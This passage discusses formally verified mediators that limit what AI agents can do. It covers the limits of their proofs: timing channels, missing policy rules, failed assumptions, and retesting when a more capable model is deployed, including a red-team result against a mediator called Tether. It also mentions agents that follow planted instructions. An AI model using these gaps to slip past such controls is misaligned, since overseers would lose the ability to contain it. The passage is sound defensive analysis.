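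The changes that developers make to complete a proof can restrict a system or introduce new weaknesses. seL4's confidentiality theorem requires the kernel to stop delivering device interrupts to programs, which is a severe restriction for many systems. A new scheduler that the developers introduced for the proof might have created timing channels, which the theorem doesn't cover. Murray and van Oorschot ask how much the changes a proof needs overlap with those that stop real attacks, and they know of no way to measure this. For mediators, the two probably overlap a fair amount, because reducing the number of possible actions makes a proof easier and gives a hostile agent fewer opportunities.

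If one of the assumptions behind a mediator's proof fails, how much the proof is still worth depends on which assumption failed and what the agent can do. A kernel flaw that takes great skill to exploit makes little difference if the agent is a simple assistant following instructions planted by a stranger, and the mediator would still stop most of what the agent tried. But if the policy is missing a rule, even a weak agent can accidentally do something the rule would have blocked.

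Some researchers have proposed estimating the probability that all of a proof's assumptions hold, which would amount to estimating q. Murray and van Oorschot doubt that this is feasible without a lot of data, and verified mediators are too new to have produced much. Companies will have to rely on tests and inspections instead, and these go out of date. When a company switches to a better model, it doesn't need to check the theorem again, but it should repeat the tests of the assumptions. For example, every attack Gemini 3.8 Flash made on the final version of Tether failed, but this is only weak evidence about what a more capable model could do.
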